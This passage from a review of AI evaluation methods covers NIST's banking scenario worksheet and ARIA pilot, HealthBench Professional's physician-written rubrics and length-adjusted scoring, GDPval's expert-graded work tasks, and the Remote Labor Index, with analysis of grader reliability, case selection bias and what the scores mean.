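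The SAR requirement "the draft must be accurate" could become three criteria in the same way: every amount matches the file, no transaction belongs to the other company, and the draft mentions the manager's note. Suppose an investigator gives these weights of 5, 5 and 2. Hollek and colleagues measure coverage as the weighted share of criteria that a test exercises. A test that never checks for the note would cover 10 of the 12 points, or 83%. Readers of the results can then see what the testers left out.

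### Judging whether a scenario is ready

Choong and colleagues also wrote a rubric for deciding whether a scenario is good enough to use. Unlike the rubrics that graders apply to a model's answers, this one is used before any model has answered. Its eight categories are the relevance and clarity of the use case, the completeness of the narrative, the quality of the red-teaming objective, assumptions about the attacker, broader considerations (such as missing perspectives), impacts, measures of success, and less visible risks.

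The questions about attackers would improve the landscaping example. A customer can write a payment reference but can't normally edit the bank's case file, while a dishonest employee might be able to do both. A system could resist one and fail against the other, so the scenario should specify which one the testers are playing. The questions about the narrative would also show that the story leaves out whether the system can search outside the case file.

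However, the rubric has no scores or passing threshold, and most of its questions are open-ended, such as how well the scenario defines its users. Two reviewers could answer every question and still disagree about whether the scenario is ready. Choong and colleagues leave open whether some categories should count for more than others, and they have not formally tested the rubric with specialists.

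The published version also seems to contain a copying error. The red-teaming objective is supposed to be concrete and measurable, but the two questions in that category are about the use case title and the scenario description. Both appear word for word in an earlier category. A reviewer who relied on the list of questions would not check the quality of the objective.

Yes-or-no criteria like those of Hollek and colleagues would make disagreements easier to find. But they would not replace the open questions, because a question like "which perspectives are missing?" is most useful when nobody has thought of the answer yet.

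### How much the specialists contributed

The specialists chose the subjects and described the likely impacts, while Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the scenarios. Researchers, not bankers, reviewed the work after each stage. The team then sought a final review of the finished scenarios from additional finance specialists, with help from the US Treasury. The paper doesn't report what those specialists thought or whether they changed anything. The scenarios are therefore only partly expert-written, and it is hard to tell how closely they match what a SAR investigator would have produced.

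The published list shows that the reviews missed some problems. One SAR scenario probably has the wrong title. It is called "AI determines when activities meet the threshold for SAR filing requirements", which is also the full description of another SAR scenario, but its own description is about detecting complex patterns such as layering, in which criminals move money through many transactions to hide its origin. The description of "Code completion" repeats the aim of the whole use case, and insider threats appear under both cyber defence and financial crime. These errors are easy to fix, but they suggest that the set contains fewer than 107 distinct scenarios.

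Some experimental evidence suggests that people review AI drafts too lightly. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for failures in shopping chatbots, with and without help from AI agents. With help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the agents' judgments and draft reports with little change, and the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. Writing bank scenarios is a different task, and the NIST team may well have been more careful than the study's participants. Still, a bank that copies the method could ask its investigators to write a few scenarios before they see the model's list, because investigators who start from the list may correct it without noticing what it omits.

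Choong and colleagues expect that better models could make some intermediate checks unnecessary, but they strongly recommend keeping specialists at the beginning and the end. That seems right for SARs, because a newer model might avoid duplicate titles but would not necessarily identify the cases that a particular bank's investigators find difficult.

The coverage of risks and benefits is also incomplete. The risk categories come mainly from one NIST document, and the researchers found no comprehensive list of AI's benefits to check the scenarios against. A test built this way may therefore cover risks more thoroughly than benefits.

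The hardest problem is finding out whether better SARs help law enforcement. Choong and colleagues note that it is difficult to link filed reports to law enforcement results, because feedback is often late or never comes. A bank can measure drafting time and the share of drafts that its reviewers accept, but both are only proxies. If the system doubled the number of reports an investigator could file, it might help the police catch more criminals or make important reports harder to find among weak ones, and the bank's figures would look the same either way. One of the 18 SAR scenarios has AI use feedback from law enforcement to improve later filings, so testing it requires feedback that banks often lack.

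### NIST's scenario library and the ARIA pilot

NIST plans to collect scenarios like these in a library covering many sectors. Choong and Greene (2025), in *NIST AI Use Scenarios Library*, invited government, industry, academia and civil society to contribute use cases on the worksheet. They noted that an existing international collection dates from before generative AI was widely available. NIST intends to publish the library but withhold some scenarios for its own evaluations, which limits contamination but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests that use them.

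The plan followed a pilot in NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which used much simpler scenarios. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan meals, help with travel or discuss television series without revealing spoilers. NIST (2025) told its red-teamers that meal planning represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, travel represented confident false statements, and spoilers represented privileged content, such as private or dangerous information.

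Stand-ins are safe and need no special expertise, but their construct validity is uncertain. An application that withholds the ending of a series may still reveal a customer's bank balance. The SAR scenarios avoid this problem by describing the actual work.

The pilot tested applications in three ways: with a few preset prompts, with red-teamers, and with ordinary users who had a task to complete. NIST published example scores for the risk that an application is not valid and reliable, on a scale where 10 is the worst:

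| Application and task | Preset prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. But the differences within each row suggest that one kind of test can't replace the others. The spoiler application scored better on preset prompts than in ordinary use, while the meal planner scored much worse. Some of these differences may come from the small number of preset prompts, three for the spoiler application and eight for the meal planner. The scores for red-teamers and ordinary users also include the testers' own ratings, while those for preset prompts rely only on trained annotators.

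The conversations were hard to judge even though the tasks were simple. Annotators deciding whether an application had broken its rules chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgments (15%). A SAR narrative would probably be harder to judge because the grader has to compare it with a whole case file.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from running models on the 107 banking scenarios. In August, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own AI assessments. Neither the worksheet nor the library appears in the announcement. NIST also lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026. Choong and colleagues have begun another round of interviews with finance specialists, and early analysis suggests that the worksheet's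 elements make sense to them.

Anyone who wants to use the banking scenarios has to redo much of the writing, because the paper illustrates the later stages with only two scenarios, both about cyber defence. Two banks that start from "Narrative generation assistance" would each have to invent a case file and a standard of success, so a model could pass one bank's version and fail the other's.

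## Clinicians' everyday tasks graded by physician-written rubrics

OpenAI avoided this problem in HealthBench Professional by publishing complete cases with their grading criteria. The test came out in April 2026 as a successor to HealthBench and contains 525 conversations in which a clinician asks a model for help. The model under test writes the next reply, and a grader checks it against a rubric that a physician wrote for that conversation. Two hospitals that run the test therefore use the same cases and criteria.

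OpenAI launched the test alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot that is free for verified physicians, pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications in the United States, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports. The test covers three use cases, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, count the conversations in each:

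- care consultation, such as a question about a diagnosis or treatment (236)
- writing and documentation, such as notes, summaries and messages to patients (142)
- medical research, or finding and weighing published evidence (147)

These uses match the product's purpose fairly closely. However, physicians wrote all the cases, even though pharmacists and nurses can also use the product, and no case requires the model to work inside a hospital's records system.

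### From 15,079 conversations to 525

OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for healthcare providers, describes how 190 physicians in 50 countries produced the cases. Some used ChatGPT for Clinicians for their ordinary clinical, academic or research work, while others red-teamed the model. The physician who held the conversation also wrote its rubric and rated the case's difficulty by scoring the model's answer from 1 to 7. A second physician then reviewed the case's realism, difficulty and rubric, and a final review resolved ambiguities and checked the medical content. At least three physicians worked on every case.

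OpenAI kept about one in 29 of the 15,079 candidates, over-representing difficult conversations by a factor of about 3.5. Cruz and Rey-Blanco count 269 of the final cases (51%) as difficult and 191 (36%) as coming from red-teaming, with some overlap. If the factor of 3.5 refers to the share of difficult cases, they made up about 15% of the original pool.

### How the scoring works

Each rubric criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or harmful behaviour. Suppose a family doctor asks whether trimethoprim is a good choice for a 72-year-old woman with a urinary infection who takes methotrexate for arthritis. The two drugs together can dangerously suppress the bone marrow. An alternative, nitrofurantoin, is unsuitable for people whose kidneys work poorly. The table shows an invented rubric and the points for two invented replies.

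| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs together can suppress the bone marrow | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Suggests a different antibiotic | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Asks about kidney function | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends a urine culture | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a nitrofurantoin dose without mentioning the kidneys | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Says that trimethoprim is safe for this patient | −10 | 0 | −10 |
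| **Total** | 25 available | **15** | **−6** |

The raw score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. Reply A gets 15/25, or 60 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, and reply B gets −6/25, or −24.

An adjustment for length follows. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives the formula as

adjusted score = raw score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000),

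with the raw score as a fraction of 1. On the 100-point scale, this comes to 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, the figure in OpenMFM's review. If reply A has 3,500 characters, it loses 4.4 points and ends at 55.6. As written, the formula also gives a small bonus to answers under 2,000 characters, so reply B would gain 1.47 points if it had 1,500.

*InclusionMed* computes the final score by averaging the scores from all cases, and clips only that average to the reporting range (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026). Negative case scores therefore stay negative in the average, so dangerous advice in one case can cancel some of the credit from others.

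The weights are an advantage over a simple checklist. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, scores each case on 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. With equal weights, forgetting the urine culture would lose as many points as forgetting the bone marrow. *ClinConsensus* acknowledges that equal weights don't capture how severe an error is, and leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

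The length adjustment is large enough to change rankings. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment and trailed it by 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards. The size of the deductions implies that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100. A busy doctor may well prefer the shorter answer, but the size of the penalty depends on a judgement about how much extra length reduces usefulness, and a small enough penalty would have kept Claude ahead.

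### How far to trust the model grader

A model grader, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, checks whether each reply meets each criterion on its list. For its main comparisons, OpenAI generated eight replies to each case, or 4,200 per model, and averaged the grades.

OpenMFM calls this grader more capable than HealthBench's but doesn't report how often it agrees with physicians. The closest evidence comes from *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), a much smaller study of five clinician-written cases. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each made 552 judgments that clinicians had also made (184 criteria for each of three replies), and agreed with the clinicians on 92.8%, 93.7% and 94.6% of them, respectively.

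These figures are encouraging, but they make the model graders look better than they are. The clinicians judged about 62% of the criteria unmet, so a grader that always answered "not met" would have agreed with them about 62% of the time. When at least two of the three model graders disagreed with a clinician, that clinician was also asked to review the criterion again. This second review would have raised the published figures if they use the labels from after it.

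Model graders' agreement with clinicians can look much lower on other measures. Ismail and colleagues cite MedHELM, in which the ratings of a panel of model graders had a correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings. The correlation between clinicians was only 0.43, so a better grader would not necessarily score much higher.

Results can also depend on which model grades the answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work at TietAI, which built a clinical system called MDIA on Google's Gemini models. When they shortened its answers from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789, MDIA's score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as grader but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer relying on only one of these graders would have kept or dropped the change depending on which one they used.

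### The launch results

For the baseline, OpenAI gave each case to a physician with relevant specialist knowledge. The physicians had unlimited time and could search the web and medical databases but could not use AI. The scores by use case come from OpenMFM, and the overall scores come from The Decoder.

| Use case | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care consultation | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
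| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| **Overall** | **59.0** | **48.1** | **43.7** |

ChatGPT for Clinicians runs on GPT-5.4, so its lead over GPT-5.4 alone must come from the system around the model, which includes a search function for medical literature and templates for recurring jobs such as referral letters. About three quarters of the lead comes from writing and documentation, which make up little more than a quarter of the cases. In care consultation, the system seems to have added almost nothing. The overall score does not show this difference, which would matter to a hospital deciding whether to use the system for letters or for second opinions on diagnoses.

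Among other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.20 scored 36.1. The 1.1-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude is too small to mean much. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the statistical uncertainty of MDIA's score at about 2.3 points, and OpenMFM reports that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from the lowest to the highest adds 5.6 to 7.3 points.

Scores also depend on how the test is run. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician is following up on an earlier answer, for example by asking the model to turn it into a table. Some testing software sends only the last message, so the model can't see the answer it is supposed to turn into a table. MDIA's score rose from 52.2 to 58.5 when its developers sent whole conversations, although they also switched to a newer Gemini model between the two runs.

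### Why 59 does not mean 59% of answers are right

A score of 59 is an average of partial credits, so it could come from replies that each earn a little over half of the available points, or from a mixture of excellent replies and dangerous ones. A hospital can't tell from the score alone how often a reply would be good enough to use, because the test has no pass mark.

The choice of cases also lowers the score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, MDIA scored 56.1 on the difficult cases, 76.4 on the typical ones, and 66.0 overall. If only 15% of the cases were difficult, which may have been the share in the original pool, MDIA would score about 73.

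OpenAI's own figure for everyday use is far higher. Before the launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Both figures can be right, because an answer can be safe and accurate while leaving out half of what a rubric asks for. But 99.6% is an incomplete measure of readiness. About 28 responses did not get that rating, and at the same rate, neither would 4,000 in a million. A doctor who checks an answer during a working day may also miss an error that three reviewers with a rubric would catch.

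### Hard for whose models?

The physicians judged difficulty by how OpenAI's models answered, which OpenMFM lists as one of the limits on comparisons between companies. Choosing cases by one model's failures can make equally good models score differently. Suppose two models each fail 20 cases out of 100, but share only 8 of those failures. If a tester keeps only the 20 cases that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%.

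HealthBench Professional is much milder than this, because it also keeps many cases that OpenAI's models handled well. Still, the effect should have lowered the launch scores of OpenAI's models relative to those of its rivals and the physicians. Consistent with this, ChatGPT for Clinicians beat the physicians by 69.0 to 55.7 on typical cases from ordinary work but was statistically tied with them on difficult ones. For this reason, the scores may understate OpenAI's lead over physicians.

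For later models, the bias could instead favour OpenAI. Some of the original failures were bad luck, and the same model would often do better on a new attempt. OpenAI can also study its own models' failures and fix them. Its next models would then improve on the cases that the selection favoured, and the results would exaggerate their gains over rivals. The rubrics might add to this bias, because the physician who wrote each one had also rated an OpenAI model's answer. A criterion that penalises that model's mistake would not catch a different mistake by a competitor.

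### Results for newer models

In November 2026, the InclusionMed Collaboration, many of whose members work at the Chinese company Ant Group, published results for 22 newer models. It kept GPT-5.4 as the grader and ran every case eight times. *InclusionMed* breaks down the scores by type of task for the ten models that did best across its five medical tests, and the table shows six of them. The first three columns group the cases by the work involved, and the last two group the same cases by the main skill required.

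| Model | Treatment | Assessment and diagnosis | Research and teaching | Safety and ethics | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 | 64.4 | 62.4 | 59.9 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 | 60.8 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 | 59.4 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
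| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.1 | 56.8 | 55.3 | 21.0 | 61.4 |

GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 in each of the five kinds of work, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 62.1 (the table omits two of the kinds). A model's overall score can't be lower than its lowest score for any kind of work, so both models beat the 59.0 that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored at launch, without being part of a clinical product. Within seven months, general models had matched the improvement that the specialised system had made on GPT-5.4.

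The models' scores ranged more widely in safety and ethics than in any of the other five skills. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was close to Gemini 4 Argon in research and teaching but 30 points behind it in safety and ethics, a gap that the similar research and teaching scores would not make up for at most hospitals. All ten models did best at patient communication, but the collaboration's five tests included only 32 such cases in total.

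The models were weakest at asking for information. When the collaboration sorted the criteria by what they check, "information gathering and clarification" had the lowest typical pass rate (66%) and was the lowest-scoring category for seven of the ten models. Reply A's failure to ask about the patient's kidneys would be a common kind of error.

Developers' own scores also need to be read with some care. OpenAI first published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, then corrected its HealthBench figures 19 days later because a test had been misconfigured.

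### Objections and replies

The Decoder objects that OpenAI built the test and then reported that its own product had won. OpenAI replies that its models also lead in outside evaluations, such as MedHELM, and that anyone can download the cases. Because the cases are public, the InclusionMed Collaboration could run the test itself, and it also found OpenAI's models ahead.

Independent testers can catch a wrong score, but they still rely on OpenAI's view of what a good answer is. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians' feedback on model answers shapes how ChatGPT responds and also becomes rubrics for measuring it. If the physicians who guide the product and those who write the test value similar things, the product will score well even where other doctors would want a different answer.

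The ranking changes on PhysicianBench, a test from outside OpenAI. It gives models 100 jobs in a simulated records system and counts a job as done only if the model passes every checkpoint. In the InclusionMed results, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 61%, Gemini 4 Argon 59%, GPT-6 Astra 46% and GPT-6.1 Sol 40%. Carrying out orders in a records system is different work from answering a colleague, so these results don't prove that HealthBench Professional favours OpenAI.

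Publishing the cases also lets developers tune their systems to them. TietAI reports that MDIA scored 62.7, beating ChatGPT for Clinicians by 3.7 points. But MDIA's developers tested successive versions on the same 525 cases and gave the system extra knowledge in the specialties where it had the most points to gain, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new patients. They also describe the result as directional rather than decisive because the margin is small.

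Another objection is that rubrics reward thoroughness. A reply that mentions everything a physician might want will meet more criteria than one that answers the question and stops. OpenAI addresses this by adjusting scores for length, which is effective against general wordiness. According to OpenMFM, moving GPT-5.4 from low to medium verbosity added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 raw points. The adjustment removes 3.8 of those points.

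The length adjustment does little to discourage well-aimed additions. In the invented rubric above, a sentence recommending a urine culture earns 4 of 25 points, or 16 on the final scale. If the sentence is 200 characters long, the adjustment subtracts only 0.6. A developer who can guess what physicians tend to list therefore has a strong incentive to include it, whether or not the doctor asking wanted to know. Cutting text can also remove content that matters. MDIA's shorter answers should have gained 4.7 points from the length adjustment alone, but the score rose by only 1.1, which suggests that they lost about 3.6 points' worth of content that physicians had asked for.

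The physician baseline raises a related doubt. The physicians did not write to suit a rubric, and a doctor's short note may be fine for a colleague who already knows what it leaves out. That could explain much of their low writing score (32.1). But GPT-5.4 on its own scored almost the same (34.6), and as far as the published results show, it had no special preparation for the rubrics either. On writing, the physicians were therefore about level with an ordinary model and well behind a product whose makers knew a great deal about what physicians look for.

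OpenAI also has some evidence that doesn't depend on rubrics. One group of physicians answered representative health questions, again with unlimited time and web access, and a separate panel compared their answers with those of models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and communication, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This makes it harder to dismiss the launch result as a product of rubric design, although completeness was again one of the criteria and OpenAI again ran the study.

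None of these comparisons includes a clinician working with the tool, even though clinicians are its intended users. A doctor might ignore a good suggestion, accept a bad one or correct it, and scoring the model alone doesn't show which happens most. Physicians who type answers without seeing a patient are also doing only part of their normal job.

### Five harder cases

Ismail and colleagues used a similar rubric on much harder cases. Practising clinicians wrote five scenarios from their own specialties, with invented patients, and an ideal answer for each. They broke the ideal answers down into 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed every rubric. Clinicians rather than an AI model made the final judgments, and the scoring had no negative points or length adjustment.

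One scenario describes a patient hospitalized with heart failure who also has digoxin poisoning. The patient's BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, has fallen from 1,240 to 680, which is evidence that the patient is no longer overloaded with fluid. All three models stuck to the admission diagnosis and missed this evidence. In another scenario, a patient with a ruptured aorta needs a transfer to a hospital with vascular surgeons. The rubric requires the model to say clearly that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops on the way, and no model did. A test that mainly credits suggestions for more treatment would miss that kind of error.

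On average, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the weighted points, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The same three models were also tested for the launch of HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Claude. One difference between the two tests is how the cases were chosen. Ismail and colleagues kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60% on it, a rule that doesn't single out one company's models but does guarantee low scores. Five cases are too few to rank the models, as the researchers acknowledge.

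Their main finding is that the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. They call this an inversion of clinical priority, which overstates the result. There were only ten trivial criteria, and the models did no better on criteria of moderate importance (weights 3 and 4) than on critical ones. Gemini met 32% of the critical criteria, 24% of those with weight 4 and 27% of those with weight 3. So the models did poorly on nearly all of the clinical content and well on a handful of easy items.

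Every model failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria (51%), but 33 of those come from a single case, about a woman with severe asthma and pre-eclampsia who is pregnant with twins. Without that case, the share drops to 31%. The models scored between 7% and 12% on it, partly because they treated asthma as an absolute reason not to give the blood pressure drug labetalol. The rubric calls for weighing the drug's benefits against the risk of a severe asthma attack, and the researchers cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received it by injection during their hospital stay for the birth. A more cautious doctor might have written that criterion differently, and with only five cases in the test, one such choice can move every model's score by several points.

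## Work tasks written by professionals in many occupations

GDPval, a test OpenAI released in 2025, covers work well beyond medicine. It contains 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own experience, and others in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital.

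The task writers had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. Each supplied a request, any reference files and a finished piece of work, called the deliverable. At least three people reviewed every task, including someone from the occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it from the materials provided. OpenAI's models flagged possible problems, such as a missing file, but the experts decided what to change. They had much more control over the tasks than the bank specialists had in the NIST project, where a model drafted the scenarios.

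OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and reports its results on those.

### One task from request to judgment

Brand and Burnham (2026) summarise several of the published tasks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. In one, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and receives a prospective client's request for a quote, along with a spreadsheet of prices. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and return an Excel file.

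A grader who works in the occupation then sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled quotes, ranks them and explains the ranking. This takes more than an hour on average. Suppose the model's quote has the better layout but includes a device that doesn't meet the standards, while the human's is plain but correct. A grader who checks each item will prefer the human's quote, but one who skims may prefer the model's.

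For its main results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three graders compare each attempt with the human deliverable. That gives nine comparisons per task. If the model wins four, ties two and loses three, its win-or-tie rate on the task is 6/9, or 67%. The published score is the rate across all 220 tasks.

Graders could sometimes guess the source of a deliverable because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one of them calls a tie and the other doesn't. Random grading would produce about 50% agreement. Averaging nearly 2,000 comparisons per model removes much of this noise, but it can't remove a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for neat slides. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original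 results and was strongest on appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy.

### Why 50% is not half the job

Claude Opus 4.1's winning score was 47.6%. (The paper also describes this as "just over half" of tasks, which is probably a slip, since just over half is the share the humans won.) Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that scores 50% is somewhat below equality with the professionals. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

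Suppose a model does reach 50%. Its employer still can't hand over half the tasks, because nobody knows beforehand which half will turn out well. Someone has to check every deliverable and redo the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time.

An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the published tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the expert reviews each attempt and redoes the task when the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert at producing a deliverable, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

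With a win rate of 50% and the same times, the total falls to about 315 minutes, a saving of 22%. If the win rate is below about 28%, checking takes more time than the model saves. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so trying it first would have slowed the experts down.

The formula probably underrates the models in some ways. It assumes that an expert who rejects a deliverable starts over, when correcting a few cells might be enough. It also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend checking a human's work. On the other hand, it assumes the reviewer notices every failure.

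The tasks also cover only part of each job. GDPval excludes physical work, conversations with other people, proprietary software and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. It can test a nurse's paperwork but not whether the nurse notices that a patient has become confused since the morning. The published tasks cover 208 (14%) of the 1,470 work activities that the researchers counted in the US Department of Labor's occupational database.

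### GDPval scores since the first results

Scores rose quickly. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), limits its claim of beating professionals to well-specified work. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. The standard GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The Pro version therefore led by about 3 percentage points on wins and ties combined, and by 10 points on wins alone.

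OpenAI ran these tests itself, with professionals as graders. In March 2026 its announcement of GPT-5.4 reported a win-or-tie rate of 83.0%.

Newer models have scores on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It uses the public tasks, and when Brand and Burnham described it, Gemini 3 Pro judged pairs of model deliverables. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the second version of GDPval-AA with an Elo rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. But GDPval-AA includes no human deliverables, so its ratings can't be converted into win rates against professionals. By late October Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GDPval-AA as an additional evaluation, outside the firm's main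 index.

The public tasks are also getting easier for reasons unrelated to the models' skill. More than half of them involve research with live web access, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are set in a period that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as a forecast, but a model tested today can look up what happened.

### The Remote Labor Index

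The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether a client would accept an AI agent's work on an entire freelance project. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Freelancers had already completed the projects for paying clients on the platform Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team cut 550 submissions to 240 projects, most of which it keeps private to limit contamination. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

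Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Three evaluators each compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three models delivered for a brief that asks for a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The client supplies a scanned plan, site photos and measurements. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to depict was misshapen and had no textures. A client who wanted to move the bath and see the room again would have nothing usable.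 Claude Fable 5 produced the best plan and 3D model of the three, but a client would still not accept its work as finished.

The best automation rate has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. The project counts in this table are calculated from the percentages.

| Date | Leading system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
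| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The October figure comes from Scale Labs, whose leaderboard put GPT-6 Astra second with 20.8%. It was only one project behind the leader (50 against 51), so their order isn't meaningful. The November figure comes from Anthropic's published comparisons, as Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

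Scale Labs uses human evaluators for its leaderboard. Hinchcliffe doesn't say who judged Fable 5.2's work, and it could matter a great deal whether a person or a model did. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge and tuned it on older systems until it accepted about 3% of their projects, as human evaluators did. The same judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but overrated the new ones by a factor of two to three. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, and agents are still weak at using that kind of software.

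The human judgments may also be less reliable than they appear. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but only 2.5% of projects pass, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. The agreement figure is therefore weak evidence that people can reliably recognise acceptable work, an ability that matters more as more projects come close to passing.

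Some of the rise in scores also comes from better testing conditions. Early agents had an hour per project and a budget of $30. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the test more like real use, since a company would also give an agent time and proper software, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

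### Two pictures of the same model

GPT-5.2 scored about 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI. It used a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, but that can hardly explain the 68-point gap.

Most of the gap probably comes from the type of work. GDPval tasks mainly involve research and writing, and usually produce text or Office files. The RLI uses projects whose results an evaluator can see or hear, so it leans towards video, 3D design, music and product images. Models have done much worse at these than at text.

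The acceptance standard also makes the RLI harsher. A GDPval grader can prefer an agent's report despite a weak paragraph, but a client won't take an advertisement that stops halfway through. Among the failed projects in the first RLI results, 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt files. Larger projects offer more chances for a fatal mistake. If a project needs ten separate pieces and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, all ten will be right only 11% of the time. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they often aren't.)

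The evidence is mixed on whether task length also explains the difference in results between the two benchmarks. RLI projects take people 29 hours on average, and GDPval tasks take about seven. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the RLI. The models tested in July still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they produced some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

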